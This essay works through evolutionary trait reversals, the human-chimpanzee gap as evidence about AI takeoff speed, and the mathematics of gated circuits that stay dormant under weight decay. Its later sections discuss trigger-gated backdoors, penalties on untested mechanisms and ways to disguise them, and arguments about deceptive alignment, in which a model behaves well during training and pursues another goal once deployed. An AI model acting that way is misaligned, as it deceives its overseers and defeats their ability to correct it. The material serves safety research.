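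*Is there a loophole in Dollo's law?* (Lynch, 2023) applied the idea to the Eurasian lynx, some of which have a second lower molar that all other cats lack. Marshall and colleagues had already suggested that a change in gene activity along the tooth row brought this molar back without reactivating any silenced gene.

A lost structure may not re-evolve even if a related one survives. Whales and dolphins still have forelimbs, but their hindlimbs have not re-evolved. The review suggests this may be because different genes start the development of the two pairs of limbs.

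The chicken embryos are hard for the proposal to explain, because birds have no teeth anywhere in the body. The review responds that the beak's horny covering may preserve much of the information for making a tooth, and that the embryos' teeth were incomplete. But if a beak counts as a relative of a tooth, the proposal could be made to fit almost any reappearance of a lost trait. The proposal is easier to test on individual genes. Genes should decay unless they have other uses, and bird genomes roughly fit this pattern.

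Forni and colleagues find similar patterns well beyond repeated parts such as teeth. Humans and some other primates can't make vitamin C because the gene for the last enzyme in the pathway is broken. The genes for the earlier enzymes still work, because other parts of metabolism need them. Similarly, *Tbx4*, a gene essential for hindlimbs, is active in the developing genitals of pythons. In snakes, one of its control elements no longer helps build legs but still helps build genitals.

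Occasional use can also preserve a mechanism. Forni and colleagues report that *Leptopilina heterotoma*, a parasitoid wasp whose larvae feed on other insects, makes fat in lean hosts and stops in fatty ones. Biologists had thought that the ancestor of parasitoid wasps lost this ability more than 200 million years ago. It seemed lost because many hosts supply enough fat that the wasps don't need to make their own.

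A mechanism that is a burden to maintain can disappear faster than Marshall and colleagues' calculation implies. In blind cavefish, genes for burdensome traits such as eyes and pigment show signs that selection favoured their breakdown. Weight decay, which shrinks a neural network's weights during training, is a rough counterpart to this pressure.

### How reliable are the evolutionary trees?

Most evidence that structures have returned in nature comes from evolutionary trees. Biologists record which living species have a structure, infer which ancestors had it, and look for a lineage that lost it and later regained it. They can infer a return that never happened if the tree is wrong, a species is missing, or the structure affects how often species split or die out. Wiens acknowledged that his dates for the frog's teeth depended on the accuracy of earlier reconstructions and estimated divergence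 times.

Some freshwater fish called loaches have acid-producing stomachs, although most of their relatives have none. These loaches seem much more likely to have inherited the stomach through an unbroken line of ancestors that had one than to have evolved it again after losing it. This was harder to see when the comparison included only two closely related families with stomachs. Gonçalves, Castro and colleagues (2016), in *The Gastric Phenotype in the Cypriniform Loaches*, examined two species from a third family, on an older branch of the loach tree, and found that both had the glands and acid pump of a true stomach.

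The most direct challenge to the reuse proposal also comes from an evolutionary tree. *Rampant tooth loss across 200 million years of frog evolution* uses 524 amphibian species to infer that frogs completely lost their teeth at least 22 times, and that teeth later returned to the upper jaw in six of those cases. If the toothless ancestors had no teeth anywhere, those six cases contradict the proposal. But the best-supported model used a single rate for losing and regaining teeth. If regaining teeth is much harder than losing them, some of the six lineages may never have lost their teeth, even though their relatives did.

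Forni and colleagues argue that several other reversals have held up under newer methods, including the return of wings in stick insects and of egg-laying in lizards and snakes. The 2025 review still describes the egg-laying cases as contested, because the new eggshell could be a different structure that only resembles the old one.

Enamel genes could help settle the question for frogs, as they did for birds. If the toothed species have intact enamel genes and each toothless relative has different disabling mutations, repeated loss would explain the pattern better than loss and return.

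## Whether a simple change separated humans from chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six or seven million years ago, which is recent in animal evolution. Since then, only the human lineage has produced writing, cities and nuclear power. Some people who forecast AI progress argue that if a few million years of small genetic changes could produce human abilities from an ape's, a small change to an AI system might also bring a sudden and very general gain in ability. They cite this as a reason to expect a fast takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

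Experimenters could turn on one gene in a fly and watch an extra eye grow, but nobody can rerun human evolution with one change left out. The dispute is therefore about how to explain an event that happened only once.

### How small the change was

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes happened in the human lineage. Describing 17.5 million changed letters in a genome of three billion takes about ten bits per change, or 23 megabytes. This is only an upper limit on the change that mattered, because most of the differences have no noticeable effect and nobody knows how many affect intelligence. But it is almost a million times the size of the 26-byte adapter that improved a language model's maths. Because 23 megabytes is enough to describe plenty of new machinery, the similarity of the genomes doesn't show that chimpanzees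 have human abilities that a trigger could switch on.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees would be better evidence if chimpanzees already had most of the parts. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this comparison and its implications for AI in writing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, sketched how a human might differ from a chimpanzee. In his sketch, chimpanzees have perception, some control over imagination, a library of concepts, and memory for both events and skills, and humans have all of these plus reflection. Both species therefore share the mechanism, all of whose parts chimpanzees use every day, and reflection is the small addition that puts those parts to new use. He offered the sketch as an illustration and gave no evidence that reflection is what chimpanzees lack.

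Tests on young children fit part of the sketch. In 2007, Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same set of problems to chimpanzees and to children of about two and a half. Both groups scored about 68% on problems about space, quantity and cause. On problems that required learning from others or understanding their intentions, the children scored about 74% and the chimpanzees about 36%. The demonstrators were human, which may have put the chimpanzees at a disadvantage, but the result suggests that the early difference is mostly in social learning.

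### Christiano's reply

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that natural selection barely favoured technology, science or culture until late. A chimpanzee's success in leaving offspring depends little on any of them, so a simple change could have made chimpanzees much better at all three and still not spread through the population. Once such skills began to affect survival, they could improve very quickly. To someone measuring technology, this would look like a sudden jump, even if the traits under selection had changed gradually.

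Christiano gave two reasons why natural selection might not favour culture despite its value. Selection can't favour a trait now for the benefits it will bring to distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, but most of the benefit of shared knowledge goes to the group, so an ape that teaches others gains little.

AI developers want useful systems from the start. If a simple change would make their systems much more useful, Christiano expects them to find it early, while the systems are still weak and the gain is modest. He predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. This is very fast by ordinary standards, and he called it a slow takeoff only by comparison with Yudkowsky's view.

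Christiano's claim is about the AI field as a whole. He accepted that gradient descent often starts improving a skill only partway through training a single network. A network could therefore gain an ability abruptly without contradicting his claim, as long as other systems could already do something nearly as useful.

### Was culture within easy reach?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named this reply the "changing selection pressures argument" and examined it in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He thought it depended on two claims, both of which he found hard to define precisely. He gave a 50% probability to the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and 30% to the claim that humans will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems.

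Ngo considered three explanations for why chimpanzees have so little culture, despite good general and social skills. The first, to which he gave 40%, is that culture isn't very useful to an animal until those other skills are nearly human. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*. On average, the first failure then comes at attempt

1 / (1 − *p*),

which is the tenth attempt if *p* is 90% and the twentieth if it is 95%. A slightly better memory could double how long a skill lasts. However, as one reader objected, catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house. As copying improves, different skills may become reliable at different times, so the total stock of knowledge could still grow smoothly.

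Ngo gave 45% to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that selection did not directly favour culture. Language needs a speaker and a listener, but the speaker may lie and the listener may never return the favour. Many animals have evolved altruistic behaviour despite similar obstacles, perhaps because it began among relatives. Ngo still found it plausible that a few thousand years of selective breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

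The remaining 15% was assigned to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve in an animal without strong general skills. Human infants learn language very easily, and evolution may have needed a long preparation to produce that ability. If AI is similar, it might gain some important skills quickly once it has the prerequisites, even if developers had wanted those skills all along.

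Readers of the essay disagreed about what a "simple change" means. Some pointed out that simple changes must have occurred, since humans evolved from apes, and that this seems to support a fast takeoff rather than Christiano's reply. Ngo explained that he meant changes that moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could produce in about 100,000 years. By that definition, a simple change could consist of slight adjustments to hundreds of genes, which would support Christiano's reply without involving anything like a small trigger.

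Another reader multiplied Ngo's two probabilities and got a 15% chance that Christiano's argument holds (0.5 × 0.3), assuming that it needs both claims and that they are independent. This seemed to call for a larger shift towards fast takeoff than the small one Ngo reported. Ngo replied that his essay rebutted a rebuttal of one piece of evidence, and that each extra layer reduces how much one can change one's mind about the original question.

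Ngo's doubts about the second claim apply to training. Researchers can overlook good ideas for years, as they did with neural networks after Minsky and Papert's critical book *Perceptrons*. Meanwhile, computing power keeps growing, so an idea adopted late may produce a larger jump than it would have earlier. Developers may also be unable to specify the ability they want. If they train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, as happened with GPT-3, training selects for something other than usefulness, much as evolution did.

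### What one success reveals about possible minds

Yudkowsky thought Christiano's reply missed the main lesson. He argued that chimpanzees are useless for building a nuclear plant because they are not general enough, and the job draws on many fields that no ancestor ever faced. Humans can do it with brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another. He took this to show that, whatever natural selection favoured, a small addition to a mind adapted to chimpanzee life can make it generalise far more widely.

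He accepted that people who select for generality would probably follow a different path from evolution's. But he objected that Christiano had not described that path, and had simply gone back to assuming smooth progress after explaining away the main counterexample.

Yudkowsky also compared the threshold to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons multiplies the last by some factor. At a factor of 0.999, a thousand neutrons dwindle to almost nothing after 10,000 generations. At 1.001, they become about 22 million. The two factors differ by only 0.2%, yet no reactor with a factor between them would reliably indicate the second one's output. Christiano rejected such models of AI, arguing that if one system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and so would have done so first.

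Yudkowsky correctly infers that natural selection took at least one path from an ape to a much more general mind. But the human example provides little evidence of how short that path was, given the 23 megabytes of genetic differences, or of how common such paths are. Only a species that had already become intelligent could ask how common they are, so even a very unlikely combination of mutations would seem inevitable to that species.

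### Culture as the explanation

The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical sudden gain in an AI system's general ability that its safety training does not keep up with. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) attributes the human jump to a peculiarity of animal evolution. Pope writes that in most species, nearly everything an animal learns during its life is lost when it dies. The next generation inherits slightly different genes and has to learn almost everything again.

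If a brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation, while natural selection completes one round. Pope estimates that even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge would still accumulate about 100,000 times faster than through genetic evolution. Brains could have improved smoothly for millions of years, and the jump would have come when human ancestors started to pass on enough of what they learned.

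AI developers spend most of their computing power on training and keep the results in the weights, so Pope sees no comparable loss of learning that a small change could recover. He thinks AI progress could still speed up suddenly if AI systems take over AI research or improve their own training data, but he argues that the human case is not evidence for this.

Critics pointed out that many animals also learn from their parents. Pope replied that this kind of learning has already reached its limit in other animals. Each generation of lions passes on about as much hunting technique as it received, so the total doesn't grow. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't explain what allowed the human total to grow. Possible causes include larger groups, competition to outwit rivals, and selection against aggression. A modest genetic change could have pushed transmission past the point where knowledge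 accumulates, just as a virus starts an epidemic when each case infects slightly more than one other person. Culture would then explain why the effect was so large, but the trigger could still have been small.

Culture also needs a brain that can use it. One critic imagined a meerkat that knew everything its ancestors had ever learned, and guessed that it would live like an ordinary meerkat, perhaps 30% better. The capacity to use inherited knowledge may have risen abruptly during human evolution.

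The timing, however, supports Pope's view. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, but farming began only around 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago. If a genetic trigger produced the species, most of the trigger's visible effects came after more than 250,000 years of further learning and perhaps further evolution. The fly's eye, by contrast, grows within days of the experimenter turning on *eyeless*.

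### What one gene can do to a brain

Some individual genes have large effects on the brain. *ARHGAP11B*, known only in humans and extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, arose about five million years ago as a partial copy of an older gene. Later, a change to one DNA letter altered how cells process the gene's RNA and gave the protein a new ending. This ending lets the gene increase the number of basal progenitors, cells that produce neurons for the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

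*Human-specific ARHGAP11B increases size and folding of primate neocortex in the fetal marmoset* (Heide, Haffner and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment that put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys with nearly smooth brains. The researchers used a virus to insert the gene along with its own human control region, then examined the fetuses about 50 days before their normal birth date. The neocortex was larger than in ordinary fetuses and had begun to fold. It also contained more basal progenitors and more upper-layer neurons, which are the last to form.

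Fischer, Fernández Ortuño and colleagues made a closer comparison in 2022 using organoids, small clumps of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Adding *ARHGAP11B* to chimpanzee organoids doubled the number of basal progenitors. Blocking the gene's action in human organoids reduced the number to about the chimpanzee level. A single gene seems to account for much of the difference between the two species in this one step of brain development.

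The gene increases the output of a process that marmosets and chimpanzees already use to build their brains. None of these experiments found a dormant programme for building a human brain.

They also leave the effect on ability mostly unknown. The marmosets were never born, and organoids have no behavior to test. In 2021, Xing, Kubik-Zahorodna and colleagues found that adult mice with the gene had a larger neocortex and more flexible memory, but this falls far short of language or toolmaking. Fossils suggest that the gene alone was not enough. Brains in the human lineage stayed close to ape size for about three million years after the original duplication, although the crucial one-letter change may have come much later. Neanderthals also had the gene, and their brains were at least as large as those of modern humans.

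### Why evolution had not already made the change

Natural selection gives a general reason to doubt that any simple change could greatly improve an evolved organ. If one mutation would make an animal much better at surviving and reproducing, that mutation has probably occurred before and its carriers have left more descendants, so the species should already have it. If it doesn't, the mutation probably has a hidden drawback.

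Yudkowsky called this argument, as applied to intelligence, "Algernon's law", after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon* that becomes brilliant after an operation, then declines and dies. The law is that any simple change that greatly increases human intelligence must have been a net disadvantage in evolution. It needs exceptions, because the same reasoning applied to apes seven million years ago, and their descendants became much more intelligent.

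It also needs time. In a breeding population of *N* animals, each with two copies of the genome, let *u* be the chance per generation that a particular mutation occurs in one copy, and *s* the advantage it gives. About 2*Nu* new copies of the mutation arise in each generation, and each has a chance of roughly 2*s* of spreading rather than dying out by bad luck. The average wait for a successful one is therefore

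1 / (4*Nus*) generations.

For a particular one-letter change in a population of 10,000, with a mutation rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and an advantage of 1%, the wait is about 208,000 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about five million years, which is most of the time since humans and chimpanzees split. If any of a thousand different mutations would do, the wait is only about 5,000 years. So the optimality argument is strong when many mutations could make the improvement and weak when only one could. A trigger with a large effective key size is hard to find by natural selection as well as by random search.

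In their 2009 paper *The Wisdom of Nature*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg turned the argument into a test for proposals to enhance humans. They asked why humans haven't already evolved the proposed change if it is beneficial, and described three kinds of satisfactory answer.

The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a brain that used more would have been dangerous when food was scarce. Now that food is more plentiful, people might be able to support such a brain.

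Evolution may also have favoured something other than what people value. Contraceptive pills are chemically simple and many people value them highly, but natural selection would tend to remove a mutation with the same effect because its carriers would have fewer children.

The third answer is that evolution could not produce the change. Humans with a poor diet would benefit from making their own vitamin C, but their gene for it has lost whole stretches of DNA. No single mutation can repair the gene, and a partial repair brings no advantage for selection to act on.

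Ngo's three explanations for the lack of culture in chimpanzees match these answers fairly well. Culture may have become worth having only after other skills improved, which is a changed trade-off. Selection may not have favoured it because fitness and technological ability are different things, which is Christiano's view. Or it may have been too complex for chimpanzees to evolve from where they were. Under each explanation, a large gain could go unmade for millions of years, but they imply different things about AI. If Christiano is right, developers can avoid sudden jumps by selecting for what they want. Under the other two explanations, sudden jumps could happen even if developers do this throughout.

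### The same argument applied to training

The optimality argument should also apply to a trained network, with the training loss (the average error that gradient descent reduces) in place of fitness. This is an inference from how gradient descent works rather than an experimental result. If a small adjustment to the weights would greatly lower the loss, the gradient would normally point towards it, and training should already have made it. Gradient descent also finds such changes much faster than natural selection, because it computes a slope for every weight at once instead of relying on random mutations.

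Suppose someone moves the trained weights a small distance *ε* in some direction. The loss changes by approximately

*gε* + ½*hε*²,

where *g* is the slope of the loss in that direction and *h* is its curvature. At the bottom of a valley, *g* is zero and *h* is not negative, so no sufficiently small step lowers the loss. But the slope of a different goal, such as the share of maths problems the model answers correctly, need not be zero at the same point. If that slope is *m*, the step improves the other goal by about *mε*.

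With *h* and *m* both equal to 1 and a step of 0.01, the gain on the other goal is 0.01, which is 200 times the 0.00005 rise in training loss. A small step can therefore improve performance on a goal the network was not trained for while barely raising its training loss. This would help to explain why thirteen numbers could improve a model's maths so much after pretraining, since reinforcement learning on checked answers rewards a different goal from predicting text.

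A large gain in ability may also reduce the loss only slightly. Pretraining averages the error over all the text, so an ability that reduces the error by 2 units on one token in a million lowers the average by only 0.000002. A model could finish training with most of that improvement still to be made. Similarly, selection for the hornworm's green form is weaker when hot weather is rare.

Trade-offs can also change for a language model between pretraining and use. Pretraining text includes many answers without working, so writing out the steps would be a poor way to predict that text. A user, however, may be happy to wait while the model writes a thousand tokens of working, which would help it answer the question. Pretraining could therefore leave the habit of writing out steps weak even though the model has the skills for it.

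The argument therefore predicts that small triggers with large effects will mostly serve goals that the earlier training did not reward, and that such triggers will become harder to find. By Christiano's argument, applied to a single model, developers who start training directly for a goal should get the easy gains first, so later searches for a tiny change that greatly improves the same score should usually fail.

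These predictions have exceptions, because the calculation covers only small steps from a minimum of the loss. Developers usually stop pretraining before reaching a minimum, while the loss is still falling slowly. A change described by few numbers can also move the weights a long way, since one number in an adapter can shift thousands of weights at once, and there may be a lower minimum beyond a region of higher loss.

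A closed gate can also keep gradient descent from finding an improvement. Suppose a mechanism lowers the loss by *a* × *b*, where *a* is the mechanism's strength and *b* is how far its gate is open. The slope of the loss with respect to *a* is proportional to *b*, and vice versa, so both slopes are zero when *a* and *b* are both zero. If the gate is slightly open, training can begin to strengthen the mechanism, which steepens the slope for *b* and so leads training to open the gate further.

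## A circuit that stays switched off during training

The product *a* × *b* treats the gate as one number that is the same for every input. A gate that waits for a trigger has to respond to the input, so a closer model is a network with the output

*y*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*) × *m*(*x*).

In this constructed case, *f* does the network's ordinary work on an input *x*, *m* is a large mechanism that plays chess, and *g* is a gate that equals 0 when closed and 1 when fully open. The gate opens only for a certain phrase, which never occurs in the training data.

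### Why training neither builds nor repairs the mechanism

For one training example, the gradient for a weight *w* inside *m* is

(∂*L*/∂*y*) × *g*(*x*) × (∂*m*/∂*w*).

The first factor is how fast the loss *L* changes with the network's output, and the last is how fast the mechanism's output changes with the weight. The middle factor is 0 for every training example, so the gradient is 0 no matter how much the mechanism could help. If the weights of *m* start out random, training never turns them into a chess player. If someone copies a working chess player into *m* and then damages it, further training does not repair the damage.

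The gate has weights of its own. For one of these, *v*, the gradient is

(∂*L*/∂*y*) × *m*(*x*) × (∂*g*/∂*v*).

This product does not contain *g*(*x*), so a closed gate can still receive a gradient if a small change in *v* would start to open it. Some network designs rely on this. In *ReZero is All You Need* (2020), a learned number that starts at zero multiplies the output of each block of layers. The blocks contribute nothing at first, but the first step of gradient descent moves these numbers away from zero, and the weights inside the blocks can then start to learn. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) describes a similar case where a block's last table of weights starts at zero. The gradient for that table depends on the signals entering it and the error coming back, not on the table's own values, so the block becomes active after a single update.

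Other gates are flat when closed. A common type outputs 0 for any negative score, so a small change to a clearly negative score has no effect. Both gradients are then zero, so both the gate and the mechanism are stuck. *Complex-valued Phase-Coherent Transformers* (2026) reports an example. On a copying task, the scores entering its gates could range from −5.66 to 5.66, but a standard setting then subtracted 6.93, so even the highest possible score was −1.27. Gates that are flat below zero were closed for every input, no parameter received a gradient, and accuracy stayed at chance. Gates based on the sigmoid, a smooth curve whose slope is never exactly zero, did not need a different setting.

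### What changes when the gate is slightly open

If *g* is 0.001 on ordinary examples, the gradients for *m* are a thousandth of their full size. Plain gradient descent would then train the mechanism a thousand times more slowly. But most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adjusts for the size of the gradients. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, give its update for a weight *w* in a form equivalent to

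new *w* = (1 − *ηλ*) × old *w* − *η* × *G* / (√*S* + *ε*).

Here *η* is the learning rate, which sets the step size, and *λ* is the strength of weight decay. *G* is a running average of recent gradients, *S* is a running average of their squares, and *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If every gradient shrinks by a factor of a thousand, so do *G* and √*S*, and their ratio hardly changes unless the gradients become comparable to *ε*. AdamW could therefore train the mechanism at nearly full speed through a gate that is only a thousandth open. If the gate is exactly closed, *G* is zero and the step is zero.

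If the gate opened even slightly on ordinary text, training would reshape the chess player into whatever best reduced the loss on that text. The mechanism stays dormant only if the gate stays completely closed on ordinary examples while the rest of the network changes. The gate reads signals from layers that *f* also uses, and training keeps adjusting those layers to improve *f*, which could open the gate by accident. Training would then close the gate again or weaken the mechanism if its output raised the loss, and strengthen the mechanism if its output lowered the loss.

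Training corrects a gate that opens on ordinary text, but it does not correct one that has stopped opening for its trigger phrase, because the phrase never occurs during training and so the failure causes no error.

### How fast unused weights shrink

The first part of the AdamW update shrinks every weight by a fraction *ηλ* at each step. This is weight decay, and without a gradient it is the only thing that happens to a weight. After *n* steps, an otherwise untouched weight has shrunk to a fraction

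(1 − *ηλ*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*ηλn*)

of its original size. Bergsma and colleagues give 0.1 as the typical value of *λ* for language models. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the weight loses 0.003% per step. It halves in about 23,000 steps and falls to about 5% of its original size after 100,000.

Weight decay shrinks all the untouched weights by the same proportion, so their pattern survives, whereas mutations in a silent gene damage random letters. If *m* were a single layer, someone could restore it after 100,000 steps by multiplying its output by 20. Three layers in a row could need a factor of 8,000, because each layer would pass on only a twentieth of its former signal.

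The gate might fail much sooner. Suppose the phrase produces a score of 10 and the gate opens above 8. If the weights that compute the score decay but the threshold does not, the phrase stops working once those weights have shrunk by 20%, which takes about 7,400 steps. The mechanism would then still have 80% of its strength in each layer.

These figures are for a constant learning rate, but developers usually lower the rate during training. *Straight to Zero* shows that the average rate can be used to approximate the total shrinkage well. A common schedule lowers the rate along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so the average is 55% of the peak. With a peak of 0.0003, an untouched weight keeps about 19% of its size after 100,000 steps, rather than 5%. It keeps about 22% if the rate instead falls in a straight line to zero, as the paper recommends.

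The length of training matters too. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models to find the best settings. They express the decay timescale, 1/(*ηλ*) steps, as a fraction of the training run. The best fraction was about 1 at one token per weight, and it fell roughly as the inverse square root of the number of tokens per weight. This implies a best timescale of about 22% of the run at 20 tokens per weight, and 5% at 400.

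In these experiments, the learning rate rose for the first tenth of training and then fell linearly to zero, so its average was half its peak. A weight that received no gradient would keep about 11% of its size after training on 20 tokens per weight, but only about 0.005% after 400. An unused mechanism present from the start is therefore especially unlikely to survive in small models that developers train for longer to make them cheaper to run.

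A mechanism that falls out of use late in training decays much less, because the learning rate is low by then. At 400 tokens per weight, weights that go unused from the halfway point keep about 6% of their size, and those unused for only the last tenth keep about 90%. As related evidence, *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) finds that the AdamW timescale is the main influence on how strongly data from each stage of training shapes the final model. These papers measured the performance of whole models rather than the survival of unused circuits, so the percentages here are derived from the update rule, not from experiments.

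### What can protect a mechanism from decay

Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them to a standard size, can cancel the effect of decay. If such a layer comes directly after a table of weights inside *m*, halving the weights halves the table's output, and the layer doubles it again. If the layer instead rescales the sum of the outputs from *f* and *m*, the mechanism's share of that sum still shrinks.

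Sharing weights with an active circuit gives stronger protection against weight decay. For a weight of 0.02, decay with *λ* = 0.1 removes 0.002*η* per step. Under AdamW, a gradient that always points the same way moves the weight by about *η* per step, 500 times as much, even if the gradient is very small. Real gradients are noisy, but a steady component about 0.2% of their typical size would be enough to balance the decay. A weight that *f* depends on even slightly is therefore unlikely to disappear.

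Occasional use may also be enough to preserve the mechanism. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, decay removes only about 3% of a weight in 1,000 steps. If the mechanism is useful once in that time, that use has to provide enough gradient to restore the 3%. With a million tokens per step, that is one use per billion tokens. A large training set contains many rare things, so an ability that seems unused to the model's developers may have been used occasionally during training.

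### What can exist and what training finds

A programmer could write the weights of the constructed network by hand. For a phrase of nine tokens, the gate needs nine detectors, each of which outputs 1 if its token is in the right place and 0 otherwise. The gate adds these outputs, subtracts 8 and replaces any negative result with 0, so it equals 1 for the full phrase and 0 if any token is wrong. The programmer can then copy an existing chess network into *m*. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can hide a keyed behaviour in a network so well that no efficient test would find it.

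Like a planted backdoor, these constructions show only what a network can contain. The programmer chose the phrase and took the chess network from a training run in which that network affected the loss. If the phrase is absent from the data, ordinary training has no chosen phrase to work from and no loss signal to shape a chess network that stays off without it.

A large network has many places where such a mechanism could arise by chance, but that helps very little. If the mechanism needed 1,000 bits of precise settings, about one random network in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would have it in a given place. With a trillion possible places, the odds would still be only about one in 2⁹⁶⁰.

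### Would training remove a check that always gives the same answer?

A gate that detects a trigger has to check every input, but during training it never finds the trigger. The AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn worried that a model could check whether it was still in training, behave well until release, and then pursue something else. In *Training Trace Priors*, he proposed a penalty for mechanisms that training never tests.

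Jermyn described the penalty for a circuit of logical parts that each output 0 or 1. His first version favoured parts that output each value half the time. But a network that saw many cats and few dogs would then be penalised for having a separate dog detector. His revised version required only that each part output both values some minimum number of times. He thought such penalties would provide at least a few bits of selection against deception, which would reduce the odds of a deceptive model by a factor of perhaps four or eight.

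One reader suggested that ordinary weight decay might already help weaken such a check. If the weights that implement the check do not help with the task, no gradient counteracts the decay, so they shrink. A different form of decay, which subtracts a fixed amount at each step instead of a fixed proportion, could reduce them to zero. A preference for fast computation would have a similar effect. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors*, a follow-up post, found that this preference and Jermyn's penalty both favour memorising the result of a constant calculation over repeating it.

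Another reader doubted that gradient descent would remove unnecessary calculations from a network. Suppose a classifier is trained only on photos of dogs. The simplest solution is to answer "dog" whatever the photo. But a network with random initial weights might give a 1% probability of "dog" for one photo and 99.76% for another. Gradient descent adjusts those weights a little at a time and can't replace them all with a constant in one step, so it might instead arrive at a messy calculation that happens to give the same answer for every dog. This is a good reason to doubt that training removes every unnecessary calculation, but it gives no reason to expect training to create a check for one particular trigger.

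The same reader showed how to defeat the version of the penalty that favours an even split. The method uses two copies of a network, with every part of the second giving the opposite output to its partner in the first, so each part outputs 1 in exactly one copy. If the network picks a copy at random for each input, every part gives each output half the time, whatever the network computes. Jermyn agreed, but pointed out that this doubles the size of the circuit, so a penalty on size would discourage it. He was more worried about disguises that need only a few extra parts.

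His main example was an interpreter, a general-purpose program that carries out written instructions. Suppose a network consists of repeated units, each of which carries out one instruction in a language that the network developed during training. A loop might run three times on one input and ten times on another, so the unit that carries out the check for deployment varies with the input. Because every unit carries out other instructions on other inputs, none always gives the same answer, and there is no idle unit for weight decay to shrink.

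A reader had asked what would make a network scatter its checks this way, since the weights that choose the location would also be subject to decay. In the interpreter, the movement is a side effect of machinery that is useful for other reasons, so nothing else has to cause it. Nobody in the discussion had evidence that real networks work like this, and Jermyn offered the idea only as a way the problem could arise naturally.

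The interpreter would turn most of a dormant mechanism into a shared one, but the instructions that follow a "yes" would still be unprotected because they never run during training. If they are long and detailed, decay can erode the weights that store them, but there is little to erode if they mostly call on routines that the network already uses.

A trigger might not need any special instructions. Another reader imagined a model trained only on sums of two single-digit numbers, with the smaller number first. If the model then answers 10 + 2 correctly, it has done something new, but it may have used the same method as before. Bad behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could arise the same way, without any part of the network becoming active for the first time.

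### When only the aim changes

Jermyn worries about a possibility usually called deceptive alignment or scheming. A deceptive model would perform well in training because it has some other goal and expects good performance to help it reach that goal later. Its trigger would be a real opportunity to act on the goal.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, argues in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that such a model would need very little machinery that an honest model lacks. He divides a model into its knowledge of the world, its procedure for making plans and its goal. An honest model needs the first two as well, so training builds and maintains them in either case. In the constructed network, *f* would then do the harmful planning itself, with no separate *m* behind a closed gate. The zero gradient therefore doesn't rule out a deceptive model.

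Hubinger describes how training might produce such a circuit. A model first learns a rough goal, such as collecting gold coins in the current task, and it also learns how training works. Training then extends the goal to gold coins at any time in the future. The model's existing planner can work out that the best way to get them is to do, for now, whatever training rewards. Hubinger expects this change to improve performance immediately, because it gives the model a reason to use everything it knows about what its trainers want. Correcting the goal would take many small changes, each with less benefit than the last. He thinks pretraining alone is less likely to lead to deception, because predicting text is a simple goal to learn.

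In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) is less sure that gradient descent could turn an honest model into a deceptive one through small changes that each improve its performance. Extending the model's goal slightly further into the future might not improve performance, because deception would not yet be worthwhile. The model's motivation may also be a tangle of habits rather than a single goal that training can extend. Before a model understands its situation, a long-term goal can lower its score, and training would then work against that goal.

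Hubinger and Carlsmith both take a simple counting argument seriously. Only a few goals would lead a model to do well honestly, but almost any long-term goal could lead it to do well as a pretence. Carlsmith gives this argument some weight but warns that the number of possible goals doesn't by itself determine what training produces. Most arrangements of car parts aren't working cars, yet engineers still build working cars. Hubinger's best guess is that training would produce deceptive models by default. Carlsmith puts the probability at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, plans coherently, understands its situation and has been trained by ordinary methods on varied, long tasks.

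They disagree more about the resources deception requires. A deceptive model can have a simpler goal, which frees some of the network's capacity. But Carlsmith points out that any capable model already has to represent ideas such as honesty, so a goal only has to point to one of them. Picking one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes about 50 bits, by the same calculation as for a key. Even on a more cautious estimate, he puts the saving at no more than a millionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity.

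Pretending could use a larger share of a model's resources than the simpler goal saves. In Carlsmith's example, a model can perform 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence and spends ten of them working out that it should do well in training. That is 0.1% of the available steps, or 1,000 times the proportion saved by the simpler goal. He calls this a toy calculation, and the two percentages measure different resources. But a deceptive model would also have to keep checking whether it had a real chance to act, while its developers tried to fool it with false ones. Unlike the nine detectors in the hand-written gate, this check could take a lot of reasoning, which would create pressure during training to use that computation for something more useful.

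Hubinger agrees that deception takes extra computation but doubts that this will prevent it. Developers build larger models because the extra computation allows simpler solutions that work better on new data. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that could fit the training data did worst on new text. A strong preference for fast computation might therefore discourage deception only by making the model less useful.

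A deceptive model's goal would not have the same protection as its planner. Hubinger notes that once a model is pretending, it behaves the same way in training whether its goal is gold coins or paperclips, so no gradient favours either goal, apart from regularisation such as weight decay. He expects the goal to stay more or less fixed, but Carlsmith raises the possibility that it would "float around" as other updates changed the network. If so, pretending would be a poor way for a model to protect its present goal, and the model would have less reason to start pretending.

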